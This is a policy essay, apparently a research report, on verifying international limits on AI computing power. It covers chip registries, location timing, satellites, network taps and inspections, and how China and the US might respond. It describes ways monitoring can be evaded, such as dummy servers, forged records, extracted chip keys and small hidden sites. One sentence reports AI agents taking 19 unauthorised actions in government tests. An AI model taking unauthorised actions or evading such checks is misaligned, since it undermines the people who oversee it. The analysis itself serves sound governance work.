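Alliances remain a possible explanation here too. Eight of the 12, including Lithuania, belonged to NATO at the time, and Australia and Japan had alliances with the United States. None of the 12 was both seriously threatened and without a protector. Many democracies, including France, India and the United States, are not on the list, so an elected government may be nearly necessary for this sort of openness but not sufficient.

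The United States reported its holdings and domestic purchases for many years, but only as totals. For 2017, it reported acquiring eight warships from its own shipyards without saying what kind. Wezeman and colleagues examined 14 countries that were in conflicts or tense regions, or were major military powers, and found that only Germany and Japan had reported fully every year to both UN instruments. Japan still left out its missiles for "reasons of national security".

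Autocracies also differ in how much detail they report. China and Russia have always reported only the number of weapons they export in each category. Russia's report for 2021 listed 12 combat aircraft for Vietnam but did not name the type. Belarus, which is also authoritarian and much weaker, reported that it had delivered four MiG-29 fighters to Serbia that year.

Many reports are wrong or incomplete, whichever government sends them. For 2019, exporters reported sending 445 armoured vehicles to 11 countries that also reported to the register, but those countries reported receiving only 100. Some of the difference may arise because governments disagree about what counts as an armoured vehicle or when a delivery takes place. Neither side reported some other deals that year, including Russian aircraft for Egypt, Chinese aircraft for Myanmar and German armoured vehicles for Austria. The last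 deal was between two peaceful democracies, which suggests that omissions are often careless.

### Democracies that now publish less

Some of the countries that used to be most open have become less so while remaining democracies. Holtom and colleagues note that France, Italy, Norway and Sweden, once leaders in publishing data on their arms exports, now give less detail. In 2020, the United States and South Korea failed to report to the register for the first time, and neither publicly explained why.

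The war in Ukraine gave governments a new reason to withhold details of the weapons they donated, since Russia could use a full list to learn what it was facing. By late 2022 France, Japan, Portugal and Spain had announced military aid without officially giving exact figures. Germany also withheld details at first, but during the war it began publishing a regularly updated list. Democracies thus made different choices about disclosure even though they had the same reason for secrecy.

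Governments have also become more inclined to share information with one another that they keep from the public. In the first year of reporting under the Arms Trade Treaty, two of 54 reports were restricted to other members, compared with 20 of the 64 reports for 2021 that had been received by October 2022. OSCE members show a similar preference. In 2023, 51 of the 57 took part in a confidential exchange about their forces and major weapons, while 36 filed public reports on their arms trade. Rulers who feared their own citizens more than foreign armies would prefer this arrangement, but so would an elected government that wanted to avoid a public dispute over its arms sales.

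### Sending a form and admitting an inspector

Whether a government reports to the UN is a poor guide to whether it would accept inspectors. Russia sent its 2021 report to the UN arms register the same year it refused American inspections of its nuclear forces. The United States stopped reporting its military spending to the UN after its report for 2015, but kept admitting Russian nuclear inspectors until the pandemic.

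## What monitoring AI computing power would reveal

An agreement to monitor AI computing power would require far more of governments than the yearly forms that many of them fail to send to the UN. Other states would want to know how many AI chips a country has, where they are and, under stricter agreements, what they are doing. The answers would reveal different secrets, so a state could reasonably accept one kind of monitoring and refuse another, whatever its strength or form of government.

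### Why compute, and what an agreement might limit

Training the most capable AI models takes enormous numbers of calculations on thousands of specialised chips. The code is easy to copy and hide, but the chips are scarce, and the buildings that hold them need a great deal of power and cooling. Researchers often measure the computing power of these sites in H100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts.

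Few companies can make these chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the special memory they need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds that fewer companies supply AI chips than supply nuclear goods. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each controlled type of nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers.

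The proposed limits range from mild to severe. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs but could still develop whatever they liked. Each would gain some warning of what the other was doing.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a much stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, a limit that some models released in 2025 exceeded, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites.

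Other rules could require developers to test a model before releasing it widely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification of any such rule into two tasks. Monitors must confirm that declared work is what its owner says it is, and that nobody is doing undeclared work at known or hidden sites. Finding hidden chips mostly involves counting and searching, but checking declared work brings monitors much closer to a country's secrets.

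### Counting chips and finding sites

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number and owner from the factory onwards. Much of this information already exists. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. It could trace another 1.1 million only to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners.

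A complete registry would reveal a country's total compute, and so roughly how fast it could train new models or expand military uses of AI. It would also reveal chips that local firms had smuggled in or made at home. A country under export controls may not want its rival to learn how well it evades them or how far its own chip industry has come.

Owners can forge records, so monitors need a way to check the records against the chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. They designed the method for American export controls, but think such methods could also help monitor an international agreement. If an owner has secretly moved one chip in 20 abroad and is asked for 60 chips, the chance that it still has all 60 is about 5 per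 cent. Monitors would never enter the data centre, but staff at the embassy or consulate would have to spot replicas and swapped serial numbers.

Timing a chip's replies can also help show where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message, the chip answers using its own secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow answer proves little, because the owner may have sent the signal by a longer route. Anyone who extracted the key could also answer from somewhere else, and the check works only while the chip is running and connected.

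This method is cheap and reveals little beyond a chip's general location. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Nvidia is developing a version. The American chip industry's association called mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible", but a member of Congress says Nvidia's representatives privately agreed that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

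Satellites can look for undeclared sites, but their usefulness depends on how many chips a forbidden project needs. The times in this table assume that each H100 sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second, about 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum. The descriptions of larger sites follow Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100s at one site | Time to reach the draft treaty's ban at 10<sup>24</sup> calculations | What an observer might see outside |
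|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | Nothing unusual |
| 100 | 9 to 10 months | Nothing distinctive, since the chips fit in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 1 month | Cooling units like those on hotels and hospitals |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Very large cooling equipment for the size of the building |

Under the draft treaty, someone with a single container of chips could complete a banned run within a year, and satellites would probably not detect it. Satellites would be more useful for enforcing a looser limit, because a run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations would take even the 10,000-chip site more than nine months.

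In one test, a program searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a determined state might hide a site with 10,000 chips or more. Power records could help, but a data centre's steady power demand can resemble that of a cold store or a telephone exchange. To tell them apart, monitors would have to look into businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

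A full list of sites would tell a rival about places it had not found with satellites. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals. If the list showed where the chips and their power supplies were, it would help such an adversary plan sabotage or an air strike.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, partly because developers are getting better at training a model across several data centres at once. Anyone violating an agreement may therefore not need a large site.

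### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. But fake equipment could fool them. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly replaced the missing servers with dummies bearing copied labels, and one allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that the equipment works.

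An inspection exposes more than the number of chips. Daley lists what a monitor might learn while checking a training run, including how quickly a state can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are, which sites support national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Inspections are also slow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as ready to use but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. A large site could finish a run banned by the draft treaty between two visits, so the treaty would give inspectors continuing access at first.

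Instruments could do some of this work. Security features in chips could log the code, data and models the chips process. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually show monitors more than any other method, but it depends on secure chips from suppliers that both sides trust. Belfield describes a simpler check, in which an auditor sends a puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A late answer suggests that a chip is busy with something undeclared, but doesn't show what it is.

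Monitors could also attach network taps, devices that read the data passing through a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting them on every data cable between a cluster of chips and the outside world. The tap turns the data into a hash, a short code that cannot be used to reconstruct the data but would be different if the data were changed. An auditor can later pick some of the codes and demand the original data, which the operator sends to a secure facility. The operator cannot substitute harmless data, because its code would not match.

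The facility could then re-run a sample of the declared work to check that it gives the same result. This step brings the monitors closest to the secrets, because they may need the training code, the customers' data and the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and all that a thief needs to copy it. Even the records from the taps are sensitive. In the system described in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, they can link each use of a model to a particular chip and time.

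Both governments would therefore have to trust the facility, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". But in *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) say they think a shared data centre of this kind, together with special monitoring hardware at each site, could make a workable system.

Checking samples is enough only if monitors also know the total amount of work, which power meters and other sensors can help them estimate. At the rate assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s running all year would perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. A single run banned under the draft treaty could use less than 1 per cent of that, so monitors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the year's work to rule one out. If the limit were ten times higher, they would have to account for about 92 per cent. A stricter limit therefore requires a more intrusive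 check, even at the same site.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest physically restricting how chips are connected. Inspectors would check the cables without seeing any code or other work on the chips. Training a model across many chips requires moving far more data between them than answering users' questions in text does. Engineers could connect a group of 128 chips closely but give the group only a narrow link to the outside. The group could then serve customers but not take part efficiently in a large training run elsewhere.

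Finally, people who work with the chips may report cheating. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, three of which are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. The others are chip security features, network taps and sensors. Each layer could eventually provide separate evidence, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. People are the most readily available source but also the hardest to confine to one subject, since an engineer who knows about a banned training run may also know about the site's military customers.

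| Method | What it can prove | What else it may expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and sales records | Who has acquired how many chips | National totals, suppliers, smuggled and home-made chips | Records exist, but a full registry does not |
| Random return of chips | That the chosen chips were nearby | Very little | New, but possible within about a year |
| Satellites and power records | That a large site exists | Locations useful for attack, and other heavy users of electricity | Ready for large sites, poor for small ones |
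| Location checks on chips | Roughly where a running chip is | General location and possibly breakdowns | Working prototype, with a commercial version in development |
| Data-centre inspection | Which chips are present and working | Layout, capacity, security, and military or surveillance work | Ready, but slow |
| Logs kept by chips | Which code, data and model a chip used | Model designs and customer data, unless the analysis stays confidential | Needs much more development |
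| Network taps | That data shown to an auditor match what passed through the cable | Patterns of activity, and the data themselves when an auditor demands them | Small pilots |
| Power meters and other sensors | About how much work the chips did | Timing and scale of projects | In development |
| Limits on outside connections | That a group of chips cannot efficiently join a larger training run | How the site connects its chips | Probably needs only small changes to existing equipment |
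| Re-running samples of work | That the declared work gave the declared result | Code, model weights and customer data if the facility leaks | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Potentially any violation | Anything the staff know | Ready, but of uncertain reliability |

### Which methods reveal least for the assurance they give

Methods that only locate chips reveal the least. A registry backed by location checks and random returns would show that most known chips were where their owners said, without anyone opening a server. This might be enough for an agreement about where chips may go, but it could not show that the chips were doing permitted work.

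To check how chips are used without exposing the work, monitors would have to rely mostly on methods still in development. The methods available now, inspections and interviews, are among those that expose the most. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the approaches they examined to need years of research, but think physical access could often substitute for the missing technology. Baker and colleagues warn that cheats could probably evade the technical layers until those layers improve considerably.

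Some of this research has begun. The engineering firm Amodo is testing network taps and the re-running of computations on one rack of Nvidia chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. That test is much smaller and easier to control than monitoring a site with 10,000 chips run by a hostile government. Lucid Computing has a government-funded team trying to defeat its monitoring equipment, and the company publishes the results, including the equipment's failures.

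Chinese and Western researchers have also worked on the problem together. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. The paper sorts verification into approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and treats them as complementary. It says the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.

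*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a non-specialist, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. This would be very expensive, but inspectors could check a shutdown fairly easily without learning secrets, because they would not need to know which model an unpowered chip used to run. Governments that want to keep their data centres running have to reveal more or wait for better instruments.

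Better instruments alone may not solve the problem because, as Daley points out, AI can also help a monitor draw conclusions from harmless-looking records. A series of reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and combining those reports with satellite pictures and job advertisements could reveal its plans. A government therefore has to consider what future systems might extract from data it hands over now. If it responds by sharing less, its rival has more doubts and asks for more access.

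As a remedy, Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what the system collected and kept. The X-ray device at the Soviet missile factory worked this way. Researchers have shown how to limit disclosure in a few narrow AI tasks, but Daley says it is conjecture that this would work for a large data centre against a hostile state.

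### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Belfield proposes an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison makes sense for finding and counting equipment, since the AI and nuclear industries both depend on expensive physical plants and a small number of suppliers. It works much less well for inspections because, as Daley notes, one computing cluster may handle permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To rule out one forbidden use, a monitor has to learn something about all the others. In some countries these could include the surveillance of citizens, so the monitor might learn how a government protects itself at home as well as how it would fight.

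Unlike nuclear technology, compute has uses throughout the economy and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe judge a technology partly by how fast its owner can convert it from civilian to military use. A data centre can change tasks by loading different software, which leaves outsiders almost no time to notice the change.

Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given AI capability, whereas the plutonium needed for a bomb falls slowly if at all. A limit that covers only giant sites today may therefore have to cover much smaller ones in a few years. Models can also gain abilities by reasoning for longer after training, without another large training run for monitors to detect. Once someone has trained a forbidden model, they can copy it, so evidence that arrives a month late may be of little use.

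NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, objects more broadly that counting and capping AI like a weapon is a "category error", because AI is a general-purpose capability and countries are really competing over compute, factories, talent and energy. This is a strong argument against treaties that try to cap what AI can do, but a weaker one against counting chips, since compute is one of the inputs NIPP lists. The objection also helps explain why the count would be sensitive, since it would measure a country's industry as well as its weapons programmes.

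Governments could try to make compute more like nuclear technology by moving military and intelligence work into separate buildings and opening only the civilian ones to inspectors. That would protect many secrets, but chips in the exempt buildings could train a forbidden model as well as chips anywhere else. The exemption would be safe only if those buildings held few chips, or if their owners accepted a restriction that inspectors could check without seeing the work, such as keeping the chips in small, separate groups with limited outside connections.

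## How China, the United States and others are likely to respond to compute monitoring

Nobody has yet asked a government to accept a full scheme for monitoring compute. Researchers have written detailed plans, such as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which relies on the United States and China to lead a coalition. Governments have reacted only to smaller steps, such as tracking exported chips or exchanging warnings about AI accidents. These reactions are useful evidence, but a government could reject tracking that a rival imposes on it and still accept monitoring that applies equally to both countries.

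### What each explanation predicts

If weakness makes states secretive, what a government hides should depend on where it is behind. Disclosing the total number of chips in each country would reveal China's shortage as well as America's lead, so China would have more reason to object. The United States would still have reason to hide its training methods, because a rival could copy them. If the form of government is the cause, how far behind a state is should make little difference.

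| Government | If weakness causes resistance | If the form of government causes it |
|---|---|---|
| China while it is behind | Hides its chip totals and supply routes | Refuses foreign monitors |
| China after it catches up | Lets others count its chips | Still refuses |
| United States | Allows counting but guards its methods | Accepts monitors under equal rules |
| Weaker democracies | Hesitate if the monitor might threaten them | Accept |
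| Weaker autocracies | Hesitate if the monitor might threaten them | Refuse |

If China resists transparency to protect its regime, it should object most to inspections of data centres used for surveillance or policing, and much less to a count of the chips in commercial ones.

### Who is behind, and by how much

American companies still dominate advanced chips but lead only narrowly in AI models, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026), which cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index for the lead in models. In the Epoch AI count described earlier, at least 5 per cent of the world's leading AI chips were in China, and some of the chips with smaller or unknown owners may be there too.

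Nvidia's sales also show the gap. The company earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). That was about 2 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue, which Xinhua reported in November as $115.8 billion. Washington allows sales of a better chip, the H200, case by case, but Nvidia has stopped selling it in China. Even the H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

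China's total compute is uncertain because some of its chip supply is hidden. The Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly used front companies to buy more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Chinese firms also rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres, which a registry based on location would not count as Chinese.

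The weakness explanation predicts this secrecy about supply routes, and American export controls give China a specific reason for it. Suppose American officials believe that smugglers bring China 200,000 advanced chips a year, and a registry shows the real number is 600,000. Washington would probably tighten its controls, and China might lose many of those chips. If a registry showed that the United States had 400,000 more chips than Beijing thought, China could do little, because it does not control America's supply. The same disclosure would therefore harm the country that is behind more.

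### Published models and hidden chips

Chinese companies are much more open about their models than about their chips. Moonshot AI, for example, released its Kimi K3 model with its weights in July 2026, so anyone could download and run it. The leading American companies do not release the weights of their best models. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes this kind of openness as a centrepiece of China's global AI strategy.

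Chinese firms publish model weights even though China is both behind and authoritarian, and a simple version of either explanation would predict that such a country keeps them secret. Publishing can help a company that is behind because it attracts users abroad, and customers who run the model on their own machines do not need the company's scarce chips. ChinaFile similarly describes open-weight releases as a way for Chinese firms to make up for lower-quality chips.

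Publishing models also leaves China's main weakness, its chips, hidden. Foreign laboratories can test a downloaded model, and its size offers a clue to the computing power used to train it. But the model does not reveal how many other chips the company has, where they are or who supplied them. China is thus most open about models, where it has nearly caught up, and most secretive about chips, because it is further behind. Weakness explains this pattern better than form of government does.

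American companies guard their methods, as one would expect of leaders. They have also largely stopped publishing how much compute and data they use in training. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls on their employees to push for publishing these figures again, arguing that leading firms in both countries probably already understand the industry-wide figures. If so, the companies are withholding some information that would not help China much.

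China's openness may not last. *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Beijing was considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simpler licences for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

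Under China's draft export controls, a monitor might need permission to take technical data out of the country, though this is not a refusal to admit inspectors. The draft also casts doubt on the idea that China will simply become more open to monitoring as it catches up with the United States. Its weaknesses will matter less, but it will have more technology to guard, as the United States does now. The controls may also be a response to American ones, in which case they are weak evidence on whether China resists transparency because of its form of government or because it is weak.

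### Tracking that only one side controls

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to check that advanced AI chips sold abroad have not gone to forbidden countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026, a week after prosecutors brought the Super Micro smuggling charges, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

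*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes that version at length. The department would have up to a year to act and could choose among several methods, including location signals and "periodic on-site audits" at the foreign buyer's premises. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, points out that audits need to be random or at short notice, because otherwise the owner can move things beforehand. The bill covers only chips in foreign countries, so it would send auditors abroad without giving foreigners any right to check chips in the United States.

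The bill is close to becoming law. In July its supporters expected the Senate to include it in the annual defence bill, along with two others on chip exports (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that the negotiators needed no further approvals after Scott's. One of the companion bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so the same law would cover both chip tracking and a ban on these sales.

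China reacted to the idea long before the vote. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). Washington had reversed a ban on selling the H20 to China weeks earlier, according to Daily Sabah's *China raises security concerns over Nvidia’s H20 chips* (2025).

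Nvidia has said that its chips should have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, part of a campaign for the bill, replies that the bill's own wording prevents it from being read as requiring a kill switch, or a feature that disables a chip in the wrong place. That should reassure Nvidia more than Beijing, because the lack of a requirement does not prove that a particular chip has no such feature.

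The summons is weak evidence for either explanation. Any government would worry if a rival could use a device in its data centres to locate them or turn them off, and American regulators would surely ask similar questions about Chinese chips. China's dependence on American technology made the worry more serious, which fits the weakness explanation. The regulator may also have wanted to encourage Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, though its statement mentioned only security.

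Since then, Chinese officials have mostly objected to losing access to chips. In June 2026 a commerce ministry spokesperson told Washington to "stop discriminatory measures against China" (Xinhua, *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains*, 2026). In July Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

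In November Washington went further, announcing that data centres anywhere in the world would need an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China and several other countries. China promised "necessary measures" in response, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026). All these American restrictions combine monitoring computing power with denying access to it, so China's anger about them cannot show how it would respond to monitoring alone.

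### Countries that accept American conditions

The Gulf monarchies have accepted American conditions that China would not. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to each of two AI companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The approval required both companies to meet the department's security and reporting requirements.

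Neither country has an elected government, so the regime explanation would predict more resistance than they showed. The weakness explanation fits better if it accounts for who is doing the monitoring. Both states depend on the United States for chips and military support, and they have less to fear than China does from what it learns. They also received something valuable in return. But they accepted conditions on imported equipment, which does not mean that either monarchy would let inspectors examine its security services' computers.

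American rules also reach countries that have no such agreement. Martin (2026) explains in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that new Commerce Department rules require companies to get a licence before exporting advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies where Nvidia's products are. Nvidia says the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips.

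A sales executive at an American supplier with customers in Malaysia worried that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region", but said the firm would use the software if that helped its customers get chips. This is a company's reaction, not a government's, but it suggests why importers will probably comply. They want the chips, and Nvidia has few rivals. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* warns that foreign governments might turn away from American technology if they come to distrust tracked chips. That would be more likely if China could sell them good enough chips without American conditions.

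There is less evidence of how Britain, France and India would respond. All three signed the Bletchley Declaration with the United States and China in November 2023, but it sets out general aims for safe AI and doesn't establish a monitoring system. Britain has the most practical experience. In August 2026 its AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled tests. This shows that an allied government's experts can test American models and publish embarrassing results, although testing a model reveals much less than inspecting the data centre where a company trained it.

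India would be a better test of the explanations than Britain or France because it is a democracy but, unlike them, has no military alliance with the United States. In the test ban talks, it wanted inspections to be a rare last resort. If India accepted foreign monitors at its data centres as readily as America's allies did, that would support the explanation based on form of government. If only the allies accepted them, American protection would explain the difference better than democracy.

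### What Chinese officials and experts want from verification

Chinese leaders often call for international rules on AI. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping asked for a "consensus-based" global framework and for "technological monitoring", early warning and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. He did not say whether foreigners would do any of the monitoring. In September, China's main AI standards body warned that AI was beginning to speed up its own development. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects these and other statements. It was published by MIRI, the research institute where Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty. MIRI chose the statements to show that China might cooperate, so the selection is favourable.

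In late August, the state broadcaster CCTV ran a more specific commentary, which many observers took as a signal of Beijing's conditions for the coming talks. CCTV called on the two countries to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. It also called on the United States to prove first that any rules would bind American companies, and suggested third-party audits of how Anthropic's identification mechanisms worked. The Center for American Progress also mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

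These conditions resemble China's position on chemical and nuclear inspections, where it also objected to rules it thought favoured the United States. Asking for equal rules can be a way to avoid any rules, but it is not the same as rejecting foreign monitors in principle.

The fullest Chinese argument for verification among these sources comes from Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) argues that China and the United States can cooperate without first rebuilding trust, contrary to the usual view. Cold War arms control went ahead without trust, Dong writes, because seismic monitoring, satellites and on-site inspections let each side check on the other. Dong proposes testing models for dangerous abilities before their release and keeping records that nobody can secretly change. Third parties would run the tests, and cryptography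 could prove facts about a model without revealing its weights or data.

Dong also explains why Beijing distrusts the present arrangements. American institutions write most of the standards for American products, and only some foreign institutions get access to the models. Beijing believes such a system cannot be independent of the companies' interests. Dong therefore wants continuous, independent and jointly designed checks. The article is a scholar's work, not government policy, and it concerns the behaviour of models more than the number or location of chips. A government could adopt most of Dong's proposals and still keep its chip total secret.

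Other Chinese experts have set similar limits. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises several views from May 2026. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanging incident reports and methods for testing models, but said China would not accept assessment or compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and preferred narrow subjects where the two countries' interests overlap. The Chinese researchers who worked with Western ones on the verification paper by Shih and colleagues discussed methods in more detail, but they too left the two governments to decide what would be acceptable.

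Kimmel, a former American diplomat, is more doubtful, and argued in September 2026 that China might see a deal on declaring compute and pausing training as a covert way to contain its rise. In Kimmel's view, China is hesitant to offer the transparency that arms control requires and is building nuclear weapons to reach parity before it negotiates. If it treats AI the same way, it will put off a deal on compute until it has more chips.

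If China rejects a proposal to both count chips and freeze their number, we cannot tell which part it objects to. Suppose the United States had 10 million chips and China had 2 million. A freeze would preserve America's five-to-one advantage, while declaring the totals without limiting them would reveal that advantage but leave China free to catch up. China would therefore have a strong reason to refuse the freeze even if it did not mind the count.

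China's form of government could also make its leaders more willing to talk. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party's main aim is to stay in power, and that an uncontrolled AI system could threaten its rule by causing chaos across the country. The party may worry more about a rushed American model than about Chinese ones, which it believes it controls. That would give it a reason to want information about American laboratories, but would not necessarily make it more willing to share information about its own.

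### The 2026 talks and the incident channel

The two governments had last held formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Xi and President Joe Biden agreed later that year that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the dialogue then stopped. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart it. China announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington had issued no matching statement by July, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). So China was at least as ready as the United States to commit publicly to talks.

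On 20 September the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the United States and China tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. He said moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important. Chinese officials did not respond in public at first (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). After Xi's visit to Washington that week, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed on a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November.

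The incident channel is a small step towards transparency. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what counts as an incident. Each government can decide what to report, and the other has no agreed way to check. An alert about a runaway program would also not reveal how many chips a country has. Both governments could accept such a channel whatever their reasons for secrecy, but they might not use it. Kimmel recalls that in 2023 the Chinese armed forces did not connect an American defence secretary's call about a Chinese balloon over the United States.

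Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

The September talks left out chip export controls, the issue China most wanted to reopen. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate honestly about AI safety and that only maximum pressure through export controls can change its calculations. Pressure might make an agreement more valuable to China, but only if China believed the agreement would bring relief from the controls. Otherwise, tighter controls give China more reason to hide its suppliers. Once Iraq's leaders believed that sanctions would stay, they likewise saw little point in satisfying inspectors.

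In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes a more modest approach, "AI safety in parallel", which would not depend on a verified agreement. That may suit the two governments for now, since neither has an organisation ready to run verification. Asia Society finds that, in both countries, technical knowledge of AI models and the authority to act are often held by different agencies. A slow or vague answer to a proposal could therefore mean that a government does not yet know who should answer, much as staff shortages explain many missing reports to the UN.

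### How much access the United States might allow

Some of the pressure for monitoring comes from inside American AI companies. According to Amodo, more than 1,300 of their employees signed a 28 July 2026 letter asking the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, and Anthropic said it favoured a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". The letter did not define how pacing would work, so the signatories have not committed to letting Chinese inspectors into their employers' data centres. IFP (2026), an American policy institute, recommended that Washington use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

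The US government was less receptive. "We can't pause," Bessent said on 8 September. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Verification could address part of that objection by letting each side see whether the other had slowed down. But Bessent was explaining why the United States should keep going, and he did not propose a way to find out what China would do.

The closest official comment on foreign inspection came from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office. He wrote in September that dialogue with China must not drift towards "global governance", and that the United States rejected "a globalist scheme of control" over the technology. He did not mention inspectors, but an international body with the right to enter American data centres would almost certainly fit that description. He objected to outside control, which a government can dislike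 whether it is strong or weak, democratic or not.

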